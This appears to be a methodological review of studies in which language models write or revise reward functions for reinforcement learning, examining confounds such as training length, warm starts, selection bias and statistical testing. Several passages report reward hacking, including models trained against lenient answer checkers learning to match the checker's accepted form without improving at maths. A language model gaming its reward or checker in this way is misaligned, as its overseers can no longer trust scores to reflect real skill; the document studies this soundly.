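- training effect = F(old, long) − F(old, short), the gain from only training for longer
- interaction = [F(new, long) − F(new, short)] − [F(old, long) − F(old, short)], which is how much more the extra training adds under the new reward than under the old one

The interaction is positive if the old reward gives the agent so little to learn from that extra steps don't help, while the new reward lets it keep improving. It is negative if the agent learns with the old reward, but slowly. A better reward and longer training then fix the same problem, so doing both adds little beyond doing either one.

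A study that reports only the old reward with short training and the new reward with long training cannot show how much of the gain comes from the reward and how much from the extra training. Also training on the old reward for the longer time helps a lot, because the difference between the two long runs is the new reward's advantage at equal training length. In the main Eureka comparison, Ma and colleagues trained new agents on every final reward with the same settings, so the comparison excludes the effect of extra training. Their results don't show whether the expert's reward would catch up in a longer run.

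### Longer training on MiniGrid

Wang and colleagues ran part of this design in their MiniGrid study. As a control, they trained agents for 4,500 episodes on the sparse reward and on the first drafts, which the language model wrote from scratch. Their revision procedure uses at most 4,500 episodes for its trials and final training together. The table lists success rates in per cent.

| Task | Sparse, 3,000 | Sparse, 4,500 | First draft, 3,000 | First draft, 4,500 | Revised, 3,000 |
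|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 58.3 | 57.9 | 97.6 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 12.9 | 31.2 | 54.8 | 86.7 |

On DoorKey-8×8, longer training made almost no difference to either control, so the extra 1,500 episodes cannot explain the revised reward's lead over the first draft. No group trained on the revised reward for 4,500 episodes, but this hardly matters here because such a group could have gained at most 2.4 points.

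The result on KeyCorridor is less clear. With 3,000 final episodes each, the revised reward led the first draft by 55.5 points. When the first draft got the full 4,500 episodes, the lead fell to 31.9 points, so extra training can account for 43% of the original gap. The remaining lead is uncertain because the longer-trained drafts scored 54.8%, which is within the range of averages from the smaller repetitions of the revision procedure. The first drafts also varied so much that their 31.2% average at 3,000 episodes has a standard error of about 12 points.

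The sparse reward and the first draft fill all four cells of the design. On KeyCorridor, going from the sparse reward with 3,000 episodes to the first draft with 4,500 raised success by 43.1 points:

43.1 = 19.5 (reward) + 1.2 (training) + 22.4 (interaction)

More than half of this gain comes from the interaction between the reward and the extra training. Training for another 1,500 episodes barely helped under the sparse reward but added 23.6 points under the first draft. A researcher who tested longer training only with the sparse reward would conclude that training length doesn't matter on this task.

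For the first draft and the revised reward, the interaction has the opposite sign. The reward effect of 55.5 points and the training effect of 23.6 points add up to 79.1, but the first draft started only 68.8 points below a perfect score. The interaction must therefore be −10.3 points or lower, whatever the missing group would have scored. There is no single answer to how many points the revision added, because either change alone would have produced some of the same points.

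Wang and colleagues did not extend training with the human-written reward on MiniGrid. If extra training had improved its KeyCorridor result as much as it improved the first drafts' results, the revised reward's lead over the human-written reward on that task would have shrunk from 57.5 to 33.9 points.

### Equal total interaction or equal final training?

The same study includes a test in which an expert wrote the old reward. The test uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. The simulator comes with a dense reward that adds points for speed and staying upright and deducts them for effort. Haiku wrote alternatives from scratch, and Wang and colleagues scored the agents by their average return per episode.

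| Reward | Search episodes | Final training episodes | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's own | 0 | 1,000 | 453 |
| Environment's own | 0 | 1,600 | 882 |
| Revised by Haiku | 600 | 1,000 | 525 |

Each revised reward took up to three trials of 200 episodes, so the last two rows have the same total number of episodes. At that total, the expert's reward scored 882, compared with 525 for the revised reward. For training one good Hopper agent in 1,600 episodes, it would therefore have been better to keep the expert's reward.

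After 1,000 episodes of final training, agents trained on the revised reward have a slightly higher return than those trained on the expert's, 525 against 453. The difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so the two rewards may well be equally good, but it gives no reason to think that the revised reward is worse. The expert's reward was also tested with 1,600 episodes, while the revised reward was not. Under the expert's reward, the extra 600 episodes raised the return by 429, to 882. If they raised it by at least 357 under the revised reward, the revised reward would match or beat the expert's at both training lengths.

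Wang and colleagues conclude that training time, not reward quality, limits performance on Hopper. Their results support this for 1,000-episode runs, where the training effect was about six times the reward effect. The results are weaker evidence about how good revised rewards can be, because the revision procedure was faulty on this task. Hopper has no success criterion, so the recorded success rate was always zero, and high reward with zero success triggered the reward-hacking warning every time. Haiku responded by removing useful terms. A corrected version, which checked whether the return was rising or falling, averaged 472 over six seeds, so fixing the warning did not produce a better reward either.

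The right kind of matching depends on what the reward is for. Equal total interaction shows whether the search was worth its cost, and equal final training shows which reward is better once someone has it. The two comparisons converge when the reward is used many times. If k agents train on the revised Hopper reward, each one's share of the total is:

1,000 + 600/k episodes

The fair comparison for one agent is training on the expert's reward for 1,600 episodes. For ten agents, it is 1,060 episodes each, which is nearly the same as matching only the final training.

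This distinction also applies to claims about learning speed. On both DoorKey tasks, agents trained on the revised rewards reached 80% success in fewer episodes than those trained on the human-written ones. Wang and colleagues counted only the final training, so this comparison leaves out up to 1,500 trial episodes.

Matching by episodes is approximate because episodes differ in length. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls. The 600 trial episodes came from agents that started untrained and probably fell early, while the 600 extra episodes under the expert's reward came from agents that had already trained for 1,000 episodes. The expert-reward arm therefore probably got more environment steps, which makes its win less decisive. On MiniGrid, an episode ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of time, so agents that keep failing use the most steps. The sparse-reward agents on DoorKey-8×8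 failed over 95% of the time even after 4,500 episodes, so they probably got more steps than the agents trained on revised rewards, yet they did far worse.

### When the agent carries over to the next reward

Eureka and the MiniGrid procedure start a new agent for every reward they test. Wang and colleagues note that throwing away the trial agents wastes computation and suggest warm starts as an improvement. Warm starts do save steps, but they also mix the effects of reward and training. Write A(R, π, n) for the agent that results from training agent π on reward R for n steps, and π₀ for an untrained agent. In round k, the two kinds of search score different things:

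from scratch: F(A(Rₖ, π₀, n))

warm start: F(A(Rₖ, πₖ₋₁, n))

After five warm-started rounds of n steps each, the agent has trained for 5n steps. If it is still learning, its score could rise from round to round even with the language model returning the same reward function every time. The curve would look just like one produced by successful revisions.

ROSKA, a system from Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, develops the reward and the agent together in this way. GPT-4o writes the rewards from scratch, and human-written ones are only a baseline. In the first round, six rewards each train a new agent for 500 epochs, and the best agent continues for another 2,500. Each later round has four steps:

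1. GPT-4o writes six new rewards based on the best one so far.
2. For each reward, ROSKA blends the best agent's network with a random one, using the formula θ = α × θ_best + (1 − α) × θ_random. It tries 12 values of α and trains each blend for 200 epochs.
3. The best blend for each reward trains for another 300 epochs, and the best of the six agents for 2,500 more.
4. The new agent and its reward replace the stored pair only if the agent scores higher.

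With a simple warm start, a network that has fully adapted to one reward may learn slowly under another. Blending in random values can make the network easier to train again.

ROSKA scored higher than both Eureka and the human-written rewards on all six Isaac Gym tasks that Huang and colleagues tested. They emphasise that it used 80,300 epochs per search, or 89% of Eureka's 90,000. The total interaction was therefore similar, but the final agents may have had very different amounts of training. Eureka's agents trained for 3,000 epochs each, while ROSKA's final agent could have accumulated up to 15,000 over five rounds of about 3,000, although blending erases some of what the network learned.

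Huang and colleagues also tested fixed values of α on three tasks:

| Task | Human-written | Nothing carried over | Half carried over | All carried over | ROSKA's chosen blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.35 | 10.25 | 11.00 | 11.06 | 12.07 |
| Humanoid | 6.93 | 7.24 | 8.13 | 6.24 | 9.10 |
| ShadowHand | 6.00 | 9.56 | 15.90 | 21.58 | 24.34 |

On ShadowHand, carrying over the whole agent produced 12.0 points of ROSKA's 14.8-point gain over training from scratch. On Humanoid, carrying over the whole agent lowered the average and made the results much more variable (standard deviation 3.76, compared with 0.64). A warm start can therefore make a useless revision look good or obscure the benefit of a good one.

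These results suggest that the agent's history matters a lot, but they don't isolate its effect. The scores with nothing carried over are identical to Eureka's, so they probably come from the same runs, which lack ROSKA's other changes to the search. The rewards also changed from round to round in every arm. Huang and colleagues did not train a new agent on ROSKA's final reward or keep training on an early reward for 15,000 epochs.

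Longer training alone might well have helped on the hand tasks. Huang and colleagues print an example of training feedback for one of these tasks, in which the task score rose from 0 to 19.75 by the seventh checkpoint and reached 21.64 by the tenth. The agent was still improving slowly under a single reward when the run ended.

Matching search budgets does not solve this problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares automated methods, all of which write rewards from scratch, at equal policy-training budgets. Its two new methods, ERA-U and ERA-S, build on RDA and keep its warm starts, so the final agents being compared may still differ in how much training they have had. Because ERA-U and RDA both use warm starts, ERA-U's lead over RDA is easier to interpret than a lead over a method that starts afresh.

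### Controls for a warm start

Suppose a search trains one agent on a human-written reward R₀, then on revisions R₁ and R₂, for n steps each. Three controls, each trained with new seeds for the same total of 3n steps, can show where the agent's final score came from.

| Arm | Training |
|---|---|
| Warm-started search | R₀, R₁ and R₂ in turn, n steps each, keeping the agents that the search selected |
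| Continue the old reward | R₀ for 3n steps |
| Retrain from scratch | R₂ for 3n steps |
| Replay the schedule | R₀, R₁ and R₂ in turn, n steps each, with no selection |

The gain over the old reward at equal length then splits exactly:

search − continue = (retrain − continue) + (replay − retrain) + (search − replay)

The first bracket is the advantage of the final reward over the old one, the second is the value of using the rewards in sequence, and the third is whatever the search gained by picking lucky agents. For a system such as ROSKA, the replay would also have to repeat the blending.

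The controls can require a lot of training. Training five agents for ROSKA's maximum of 15,000 epochs each would take 75,000 epochs for a single arm, almost as many as the whole search. If there is only enough compute for one control, continuing to train with the old reward is probably the best choice, because it tests whether changing the reward was necessary.

#### Continuing the old reward

*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) includes a fixed-reward control. A language model wrote rewards for three simulated robot tasks, and one arm kept its reward unchanged throughout training. In the other arms, the language model adjusted the reward's parameters as the agent learned, the procedure made the reward's rankings of behaviour more consistent, or both. Training lasted 16 million steps for picking up a cube and 8 million each for opening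 a cabinet and pushing a chair. Across five seeds, each kind of update gave higher success rates than the fixed reward on all three tasks, and combining them worked best. The paper gives a single step count for each task, which suggests that all arms trained for the same number of steps. If so, longer training cannot explain the gains.

A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the benefit of updating a reward. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports tests on real robots, using a learned reward model rather than a formula written by an expert. Updating this model alongside the robot's policy raised success by 20 to 26% over the initial policy, but by only 8 to 12% over a fixed reward model with the same data and policy training. Roughly half of the improvement, or somewhat more, would therefore have happened without updating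 the reward model.

#### Retraining on the final reward

Some studies reset the agent before the final comparison. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write rewards from scratch for a car-racing game. During the search, each agent started untrained and ran for 300 epochs, but from the second round on it could also learn from the stored experience of the previous round's best agent. This is a partial warm start, since only the experience carries over, not the network. For the final evaluation, the study trained new agents for 1,500 epochs without that store and compared them with GT Sophy, an agent trained on an expert-designed reward for a similar length of time. A run of this length takes about ten days on one A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, which helps explain why the search used shorter runs.

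Retraining can also reveal that a reward worked only for the agent it developed with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence from McKinney et al. (2023) that rewards learned during one agent's training can fail to train a new agent. The 2025 paper's method adds a learned correction to an existing reward. The repaired rewards generally still worked when used to train new agents with new seeds and more steps than the repair had used. In a glucose-monitoring task, however, performance got worse with much longer training. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the repair. A two-by-two test would reveal such a problem, because the new reward would do well with short training but badly with long training.

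Revising a reward during training may have helped even if retraining from scratch with the final version gives a poor result. Huang and colleagues argue that a reward need not work throughout training if it only has to improve an agent that already has some skill. *EvoRS* (2026) provides some evidence for this from language-model training. Its reward system changes as the model learns, and in one control, the researchers used the final version from the beginning. The model then scored 0.7 points below the full method's score of about 57 on one measure, and 5.1 points below its score of about 66 on another. The sequence of rewards may have helped, but the original run could also have been lucky. Replaying the same sequence with new seeds would help to show which explanation is right.

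### The same reward with a different training schedule

Eureka's pen-spinning experiment shows how much the training schedule can matter when the reward stays the same. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to write a reward for an easier task, turning the pen to random orientations, and trained an agent on that task. They then trained this agent further on the spinning sequence, a repeating series of orientations, and compared it with an agent trained on the sequence from the start. Both agents used the same reward throughout.

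| Agent | First stage | Second stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Random orientations | None | Less than one full cycle |
| From scratch | None | Spinning sequence | Less than one full cycle |
| Fine-tuned | Random orientations | Spinning sequence | Many cycles in a row |

All three agents were trained with the same reward formula, so the formula cannot explain the difference between them. But the fine-tuned agent had an extra stage of training, and a stricter control would train the from-scratch agent for as many steps as both stages combined. The easier first stage probably mattered too, because an untrained agent that drops the pen learns little about spinning it.

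Training first on a different reward can play the same role as training first on an easier task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a language model to solve programming problems with a reward given only when a solution passed every test. It reports that the model learned faster and more steadily when it first trained for 100 steps on a reward that gave credit for each test passed than when it skipped those steps. Both runs ended with the same reward function, so comparing their final reward functions would not explain the difference.

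In the pen-spinning experiment, Ma and colleagues kept the same reward in both stages, so they knew that the schedule had caused the jump from less than one cycle to many. If GPT-4 had rewritten the reward between the stages, the jump would have looked like the result of a better reward, even if the rewrite had made no difference.

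## How much of the gain is selection or chance?

A search for better rewards picks the candidate with the highest score, and part of any score is luck. A new reward can therefore seem better than the expert's even when both had the same budget and amount of training. Training new agents on the winning reward removes most of this error, but some can remain, depending on how researchers choose which result to report.

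### The best of 80 equal candidates

Suppose a search tries 80 candidate rewards, each exactly as good as the expert's. Agents trained on any of them succeed 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between seeds. The search trains one agent per candidate. If the results follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 80 will be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, or about 74%. The winner will therefore appear to be 24 points better than the expert's reward, even though the two are equally good.

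If researchers train five more agents on the winning reward with new seeds, their average will be about 50%, because the luck of the first run does not carry over. The first run's overestimate is called selection bias, and it grows with the size of the search. With 400 equally good candidates, the winner would appear to reach about 80%.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Let τ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and σ the standard deviation caused by training noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of the winner's lead over an average candidate that survives retraining is, on average:

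τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are both 10 points, the best of 80 candidates will appear to reach 84% but average only 67% on new seeds, so half of its apparent 34-point lead is due to chance.

### Where selection enters Eureka's results

In the main Eureka experiment, where GPT-4 wrote the rewards from scratch, luck could affect the results at four points.

| Step | Do the five final runs correct for luck? | Does the step apply to the human reward? |
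|---|---|---|
| One training run scores each candidate | Yes | No |
| Each search returns the highest scorer of up to 80 candidates | Yes | No |
| The best of five restarts represents Eureka | Only if the choice came before the final runs | No |
| Each final run counts its best of ten checkpoints | No | Yes |

The final agents start untrained, so with new seeds, a lucky run during the search cannot raise their scores. Luck can still make the search return a mediocre reward, but this lowers Eureka's final result. Bad luck also matters when a search starts from the expert's reward, because a poor run, like the one that reward had on Kettle, lowers the score a revision must beat to replace it.

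Selection also affects graphs of a search's progress. Ma and colleagues plot the best reward function found so far after each round. A running best of single-run scores rises even if the revisions are useless. In the example with 80 equal candidates, the running best would climb from 68% after the first 16 to 74% at the end. Retraining with the best reward function from each round would show how much of the rise is real.

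The effect of choosing among restarts is harder to assess. Ma and colleagues say they used the maximum over restarts as their measure in every experiment except the test of training feedback. They may have picked the restart with the best score during the search and then trained five agents on its reward, in which case the final average is a fair estimate for that reward. Or they may have trained five agents on each restart's reward and reported the highest average, which would bring selection bias back.

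The difference matters for the headline result that Eureka did at least as well as the expert on 83% of tasks (24 of 29). Suppose the rewards from all five restarts were only as good as the expert's. Under the second procedure, the expert's average would be the highest of the six on only one task in six, so Eureka would win on the other five sixths, or 83%, by chance. Under the first procedure, equally good rewards would win only about half the time, and chance would produce 24 wins out of 29 in well under 1% of cases.

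The size of the gains is therefore better evidence than the number of wins. If single runs vary by 10 points, the highest of five averages exceeds the true value by only about 5 points. Luck of this size could decide a close comparison, but it could not produce the 80-point rise on Kettle, where the search started from the expert's reward.

Scoring each reward by the best of ten checkpoints helps most when performance fluctuates, even though the same rule applies to every reward. If an agent has stopped improving and its scores vary independently around a fixed level, the best of ten checkpoints will be about 1.5 standard deviations above that level. A standard deviation of 5 points would add nearly 8 points to the score, while one of 2 points would add about 3. On the two-handed tasks, training was less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the human ones, so the rule may favour Eureka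 slightly. Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring the last checkpoint, or by picking the best one and testing it again in new episodes.

### Does the reward matter more than the seed?

The share of a winner's lead that survives retraining depends on how much candidates differ compared with the noise in training. Wang and colleagues estimated this for four tasks. For each task, they took five reward functions that a language model had written from scratch and trained one agent on each with the same five seeds, for a total of 25 agents. If the reward determines the result, agents trained on the same reward will score alike, while the averages for different rewards will be far apart. The variance due to the reward is:

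(M_reward − M_rest) / 5

M_reward is five times the variance of the rewards' average scores. M_rest measures the variation left after removing the average effects of the reward and the seed. The table lists the estimated shares of the total variance. The last column, calculated from these shares, gives the number of runs per candidate a search would need for 80% of the winner's lead to remain after retraining.

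| Task | Reward (95% interval) | Seed | Remainder | Runs needed per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% | 4% | 1 |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% | 50% | 4 |
| Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 19% (0–70) | 23% | 57% | 17 |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% | 63% | 51 |

On DoorKey-8×8, a bad reward performs poorly with nearly every seed, so a single trial run can identify it, and replacing it should raise the success rate whatever the seed. Refinement can help most on such a task. On Hopper, a search that gives each candidate one run would mostly pick lucky runs, and only about 7% of the winner's lead would remain if the candidates were rerun. This fits the finding that longer training helped much more there than revising the reward did.

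A low share means that these five rewards differed little compared with the training noise. It does not prove that the reward is unimportant, because all five could have been equally poor, and a much better reward might exist that the language model did not write.

The intervals are also very wide, because each estimate comes from only five rewards and five seeds. The intervals for DoorKey-8×8 and Hopper just avoid overlapping, so the contrast between these tasks has some support. The interval for KeyCorridor covers almost the whole possible range. Because there is only one agent per combination of reward and seed, the remainder also mixes noise with cases where a particular reward happens to suit a particular seed.

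Wang and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis, in which the contrast on DoorKey-8×8 looks even stronger. When they trained ten agents on one reward with different seeds, the standard deviation of the success rates was 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 points for ten different rewards with one seed. The 0.3 figure probably depends on which reward they chose. If the agents succeeded half the time, chance alone would make success rates over 100 episodes vary by about 5 points. A deviation of 0.3 is possible only if nearly all the agents almost always succeeded or almost always failed, and a reward of middling quality would probably give less consistent results.

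### One search or the best of ten?

Results also vary from one whole search to the next. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* tests this by running LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, always from scratch. In LEARN-Opt, a language model writes both the rewards and the metrics for choosing among them. Each run used the small model GPT-4.1-nano and five rounds of eight candidates. Four agents with new seeds then trained on the final reward from each search, and four more trained on the simulator's own human-written reward. Every agent was scored on the same human-written metrics.

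| Task | Human | Eureka, mean of ten | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, mean of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter (distance, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
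| Franka-cabinet (success) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On average, both systems did worse than the human-written reward on all five tasks, but the best of ten searches beat it on four tasks for each system. Automated design would therefore look like a clear improvement if researchers reported only the best result, and like a failure if they reported only the mean. Readers need both numbers to decide whether a search is worth running. The mean is the expected result of one search, and the best is what someone could get by running ten searches, or about 400 training runs, and testing all ten results.

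The best-of-ten scores are probably a little too high, because the same four seeds served both to pick the winner and to score it. For ten searches, a rough estimate of the excess is:

1.54 × noise² / spread

Here, noise is the standard error of the winner's four-seed average, and spread is the standard deviation of the ten searches' averages. For LEARN-Opt on Ant, the excess is only about 0.03 and the lead over the human-written reward is 1.03, so the lead should remain with new seeds. On the cabinet task, the excess is about 0.26, larger than the lead of 0.16, so the lead may disappear with new seeds.

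The experiment also shows that rewards can score better on the seed used in the search than on new seeds. Every training run during the searches used seed 42. One version of LEARN-Opt chose its rewards with the human-written metrics, and its ten final rewards for Ant averaged 8.12 on that seed, 15% above the human-written reward's 7.04. On new seeds they averaged 7.01, so the advantage disappeared. The drop probably wasn't just because seed 42 was easy, since Eureka's rewards scored slightly lower on it than on the new seeds (5.28 against 5.55). Using one seed for every candidate makes the comparison more even, but it also favours rewards that happen to suit that seed.

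Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the search. Someone who needs only one good agent can keep the one trained with seed 42, as long as it also does well in new test episodes. Someone who wants to train more agents on the reward needs to know how the reward scores on new training seeds.

### Statistics for comparing rewards

#### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval reflects only the sources of variation that researchers sampled. Ma and colleagues calculate 95% intervals from 100 final runs, five on each of the 20 two-handed tasks, and Eureka outperforms the human rewards on every summary measure they use. This is good evidence about the particular rewards that Eureka found, but the intervals don't measure how much the results would change if Eureka searched again.

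Training several agents on a single reward misses the variation between rewards, which can be large. On DoorKey-8×8, success rates for Wang and colleagues' first drafts had a standard deviation of 47 points, nearly all of it due to the reward. Ten agents trained on one draft would have given a standard error of about 3 points, even though that draft could easily have been 46 points better or worse than the average one. Wang and colleagues used a new draft for each seed, which gives a standard error of 15 points, the right figure for judging the method. To separate variation between rewards from variation between training runs, researchers can repeat the whole search several times and train several agents on each result.

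#### Paired runs

If agents trained on two rewards share a seed, the seed's general effect cancels out of the difference between them. By the estimates above, this would remove about a third of the training noise on Hopper but none on the two MiniGrid tasks, where the seed's general effect was estimated at zero. On MiniGrid, it helps more to start both arms from the same first draft, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared drafts with revisions under the same prompt. A search that revises an expert's reward already does this, because every repetition starts from the same formula.

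#### Averages across tasks

To limit the effect of outliers such as the cabinet task, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. With seven tasks and five seeds each, it drops about nine of the 35 runs at each end, enough to remove all five runs of one extreme task. But it can hide a task on which a method always fails, so the ordinary mean and the results for each task should appear beside it. Ma and colleagues report the interquartile mean for the two-handed tasks, along with the probability that a run with Eureka's reward beats one with another reward.

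#### Correction for multiple tests

The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. With 29 independent tasks and the usual 5% threshold, two equally good methods would differ significantly on at least one task 77% of the time. The Holm correction adjusts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the correction raises it to match.

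Whether a gain is statistically significant can depend on which tests researchers correct together. Wang and colleagues corrected 12 comparisons in three groups, one of which contained the seven MiniGrid comparisons. On DoorKey-8×8, the revised reward's lead over the first draft had a corrected p-value of 0.028. This was the largest p-value of the seven, so the correction left it unchanged. In a single group of 12, it would have been the eighth smallest and been multiplied by five, to about 0.14, which is not significant. Researchers should therefore choose the groups before they see the results.

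#### Expected best score

The mean and the best over restarts are two points on a curve that shows the expected best score for any number of searches. Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting such a curve for the tuning of language-processing models. If n searches gave the scores x₁ to xₙ, sorted from lowest to highest, the expected best of k searches is:

sum over i of xᵢ × [(i/n)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/n)ᵏ]

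Suppose five searches produced rewards with success rates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The formula gives an expected best success rate of 0.46 for one search, 0.59 for two and 0.76 for five. The estimate for five is lower than the observed best of 0.9 because it accounts for the possibility that another five searches might not find such a good reward.

For LEARN-Opt on Ant, the curve would start at the mean of 5.30 and rise towards the best score of 8.07. Someone who wants to beat the human-written reward, which scores 7.04, should plan for the number of searches at which the curve passes that score. The scores must come from agents trained with new seeds after each search, because a curve based on scores from the searches themselves would rise even if all the rewards were equally good.

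## What happens when the trained system is a language model?

A simulated robot starts training with a network that can do almost nothing, so any later success must come from training. A language model has already learned from a large body of text and can often solve the task before reinforcement learning begins. Training may then raise its score only by making it use an existing skill more often, and for some models even random rewards have this effect.

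### Training on rule-based rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program checks each response, for example by comparing the final answer with a reference. Each response is a complete attempt at the task, like an episode in robotics. The basic reward is sparse, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers often add rules about length, or about format so that the program can find the answer.

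Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several responses to the same question, and GRPO compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the group has no effect.

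The checking programs make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one audit it cites, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A model can therefore score higher by learning to write answers in the form the checker accepts, without getting better at maths.

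### Searching for terms to add to a human-written reward

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, keep a human-written reward unchanged and search for terms to add to it. The human-written reward is the sum of three rules:

- exact format = 3 if the response has the right pairs of tags around its reasoning and its answer, and 0 otherwise
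- approximate format = 0.5 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, and −1 for each that does not
- answer = 3 for the correct number, smaller bonuses for near misses, −1.5 for other wrong numbers and −2.5 if the program finds no number

A correct answer in the right format gets a reward of 8, a wrong answer in the right format gets 3.5, and a correct answer without tags gets −6.5. If a group contains one correct answer in the right format, two wrong answers in the right format and one correct answer without tags, their advantages are about 1.1, 0.3, 0.3 and −1.6. GRPO then makes the wrong answers more likely and the untagged correct one less likely. As long as many responses lack the tags, the model probably learns more about format than arithmetic from this reward.

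In each of the search's five rounds, the language model Kimi K2 wrote ten candidate rewards, each adding one term to the human-written reward. Ahmadi and colleagues used each candidate to train a fresh copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then ranked the candidates by the trained copies' scores on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. They gave Kimi K2 the ranked names and scores and told it to cover new aspects of reasoning, rather than to edit the winner as in Eureka. After the last round, they combined the best terms in seven ways.

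| Reward | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 43.8 | 0.609 |
| Plus the best single term | 64.9 | 0.787 |
| Plus the three best terms | 58.5 | 0.738 |
| Plus the five best terms | 65.1 | 0.789 |
| Plus one term from each round | 66.0 | 0.795 |
| Plus five terms drawn at random | 2.4 | 0.047 |

Ahmadi and colleagues rank by F1 to balance correctness against format. But their definition counts each question once, as right, wrong or unreadable, so F1 equals 2a / (1 + a), where a is the accuracy. F1 therefore always gives the same ranking as accuracy and adds no information about format.

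#### Did the human-written reward get a fair test?

The human-written reward had the same hyperparameters and seed as the others, so longer training can't explain the 22-point gain. But it had a much smaller search budget of one run, compared with 50 candidates and seven combinations. Ahmadi and colleagues do not report retuning its weights or the learning rate. A numerical search could have tried a smaller format bonus or a larger bonus for correct answers, and 50 such runs would have taken about 40 hours on the single graphics card they used.

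The winner was chosen and scored on the same test questions, which probably inflates the result only slightly. With 1,319 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so picking the best of 57 equally good rewards would add about 3 points. Retraining the best combination with two new seeds gave a three-seed average of 64.6%, still far above 43.8%. However, the new runs used the same test questions, and the human-written reward was run with only one seed.

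Format could account for more of the gain. When Ahmadi and colleagues also accepted answers outside the required tags, accuracy with three added terms rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, while accuracy with the best combination rose only from 66.0% to 67.3%. The difference between these two rewards therefore came entirely from format. The results do not include the same test for the human-written reward alone, so format could also explain part of the 22-point gain.

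The model was probably also still improving when training stopped. A pilot with five added terms reached 59.1% after 300 steps, while the five-term combinations reached 64 to 66% after 500. Another few hundred steps might have narrowed the gap for the human-written reward.

The best single reward term gave 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, 2 for two lines, 1 for one line and −1 for none, whether or not the reasoning was correct. After training, about 90% of responses had three or more lines, so in most groups every response must have earned the same bonus, and the model could learn nothing more from the term in those groups. The term seems to work mainly by getting the model to write out its steps. Asking for three lines of working in the prompt would be an easy control.

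#### Did the feedback help?

The average F1 of the candidates rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth. The F1 without any added term was 0.609, so the average first-round term lowered F1 slightly. Three of the 50 terms lowered it severely. One gave a reward of 5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and the model learned to skip the reasoning and guess, getting 1,270 of the 1,319 questions wrong. Another subtracted a point whenever the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, so the model learned to avoid the right number. A single failure of this size lowers the average of ten candidates by about 0.05, which is more than the rise over all five rounds.

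Ahmadi and colleagues conclude from the random combination's low score that the ranked feedback produced the gain. But this combination happened to include the term for short reasoning, which had already ruined training when used alone, while about 72% of random draws would contain none of the three harmful terms. The random terms also came from the same search, so the comparison tests the selection of finished terms, not the feedback between rounds. A better control would be to write 50 terms without feedback, then choose and combine the best in the same way.

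### Reward tools written from scratch: RLAR

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the work. For each query, an agent built on GPT-5 picks a scoring tool from a library or makes a new one. It can write a checking program in Python or download a reward model, a neural network that others have trained to score responses. The agent builds its tools from scratch, and a human-written reward serves only as a baseline.

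The table shows average scores over tests of maths, code, translation and conversation. Feng and colleagues report RLAR's result for Qwen3-8B, 47.1 in the table, as a 61.9% gain.

| Starting model | Untrained | Human-written reward | GPT-5 as judge | RLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1 | 44.4 | 45.9 | 47.1 |

The headline gains of 10.4% for Llama and 61.9% for Qwen are relative to the untrained models. Compared with the human-written reward, the gains are about 24% for Llama and 6% for Qwen, so which model benefited more depends on the baseline.

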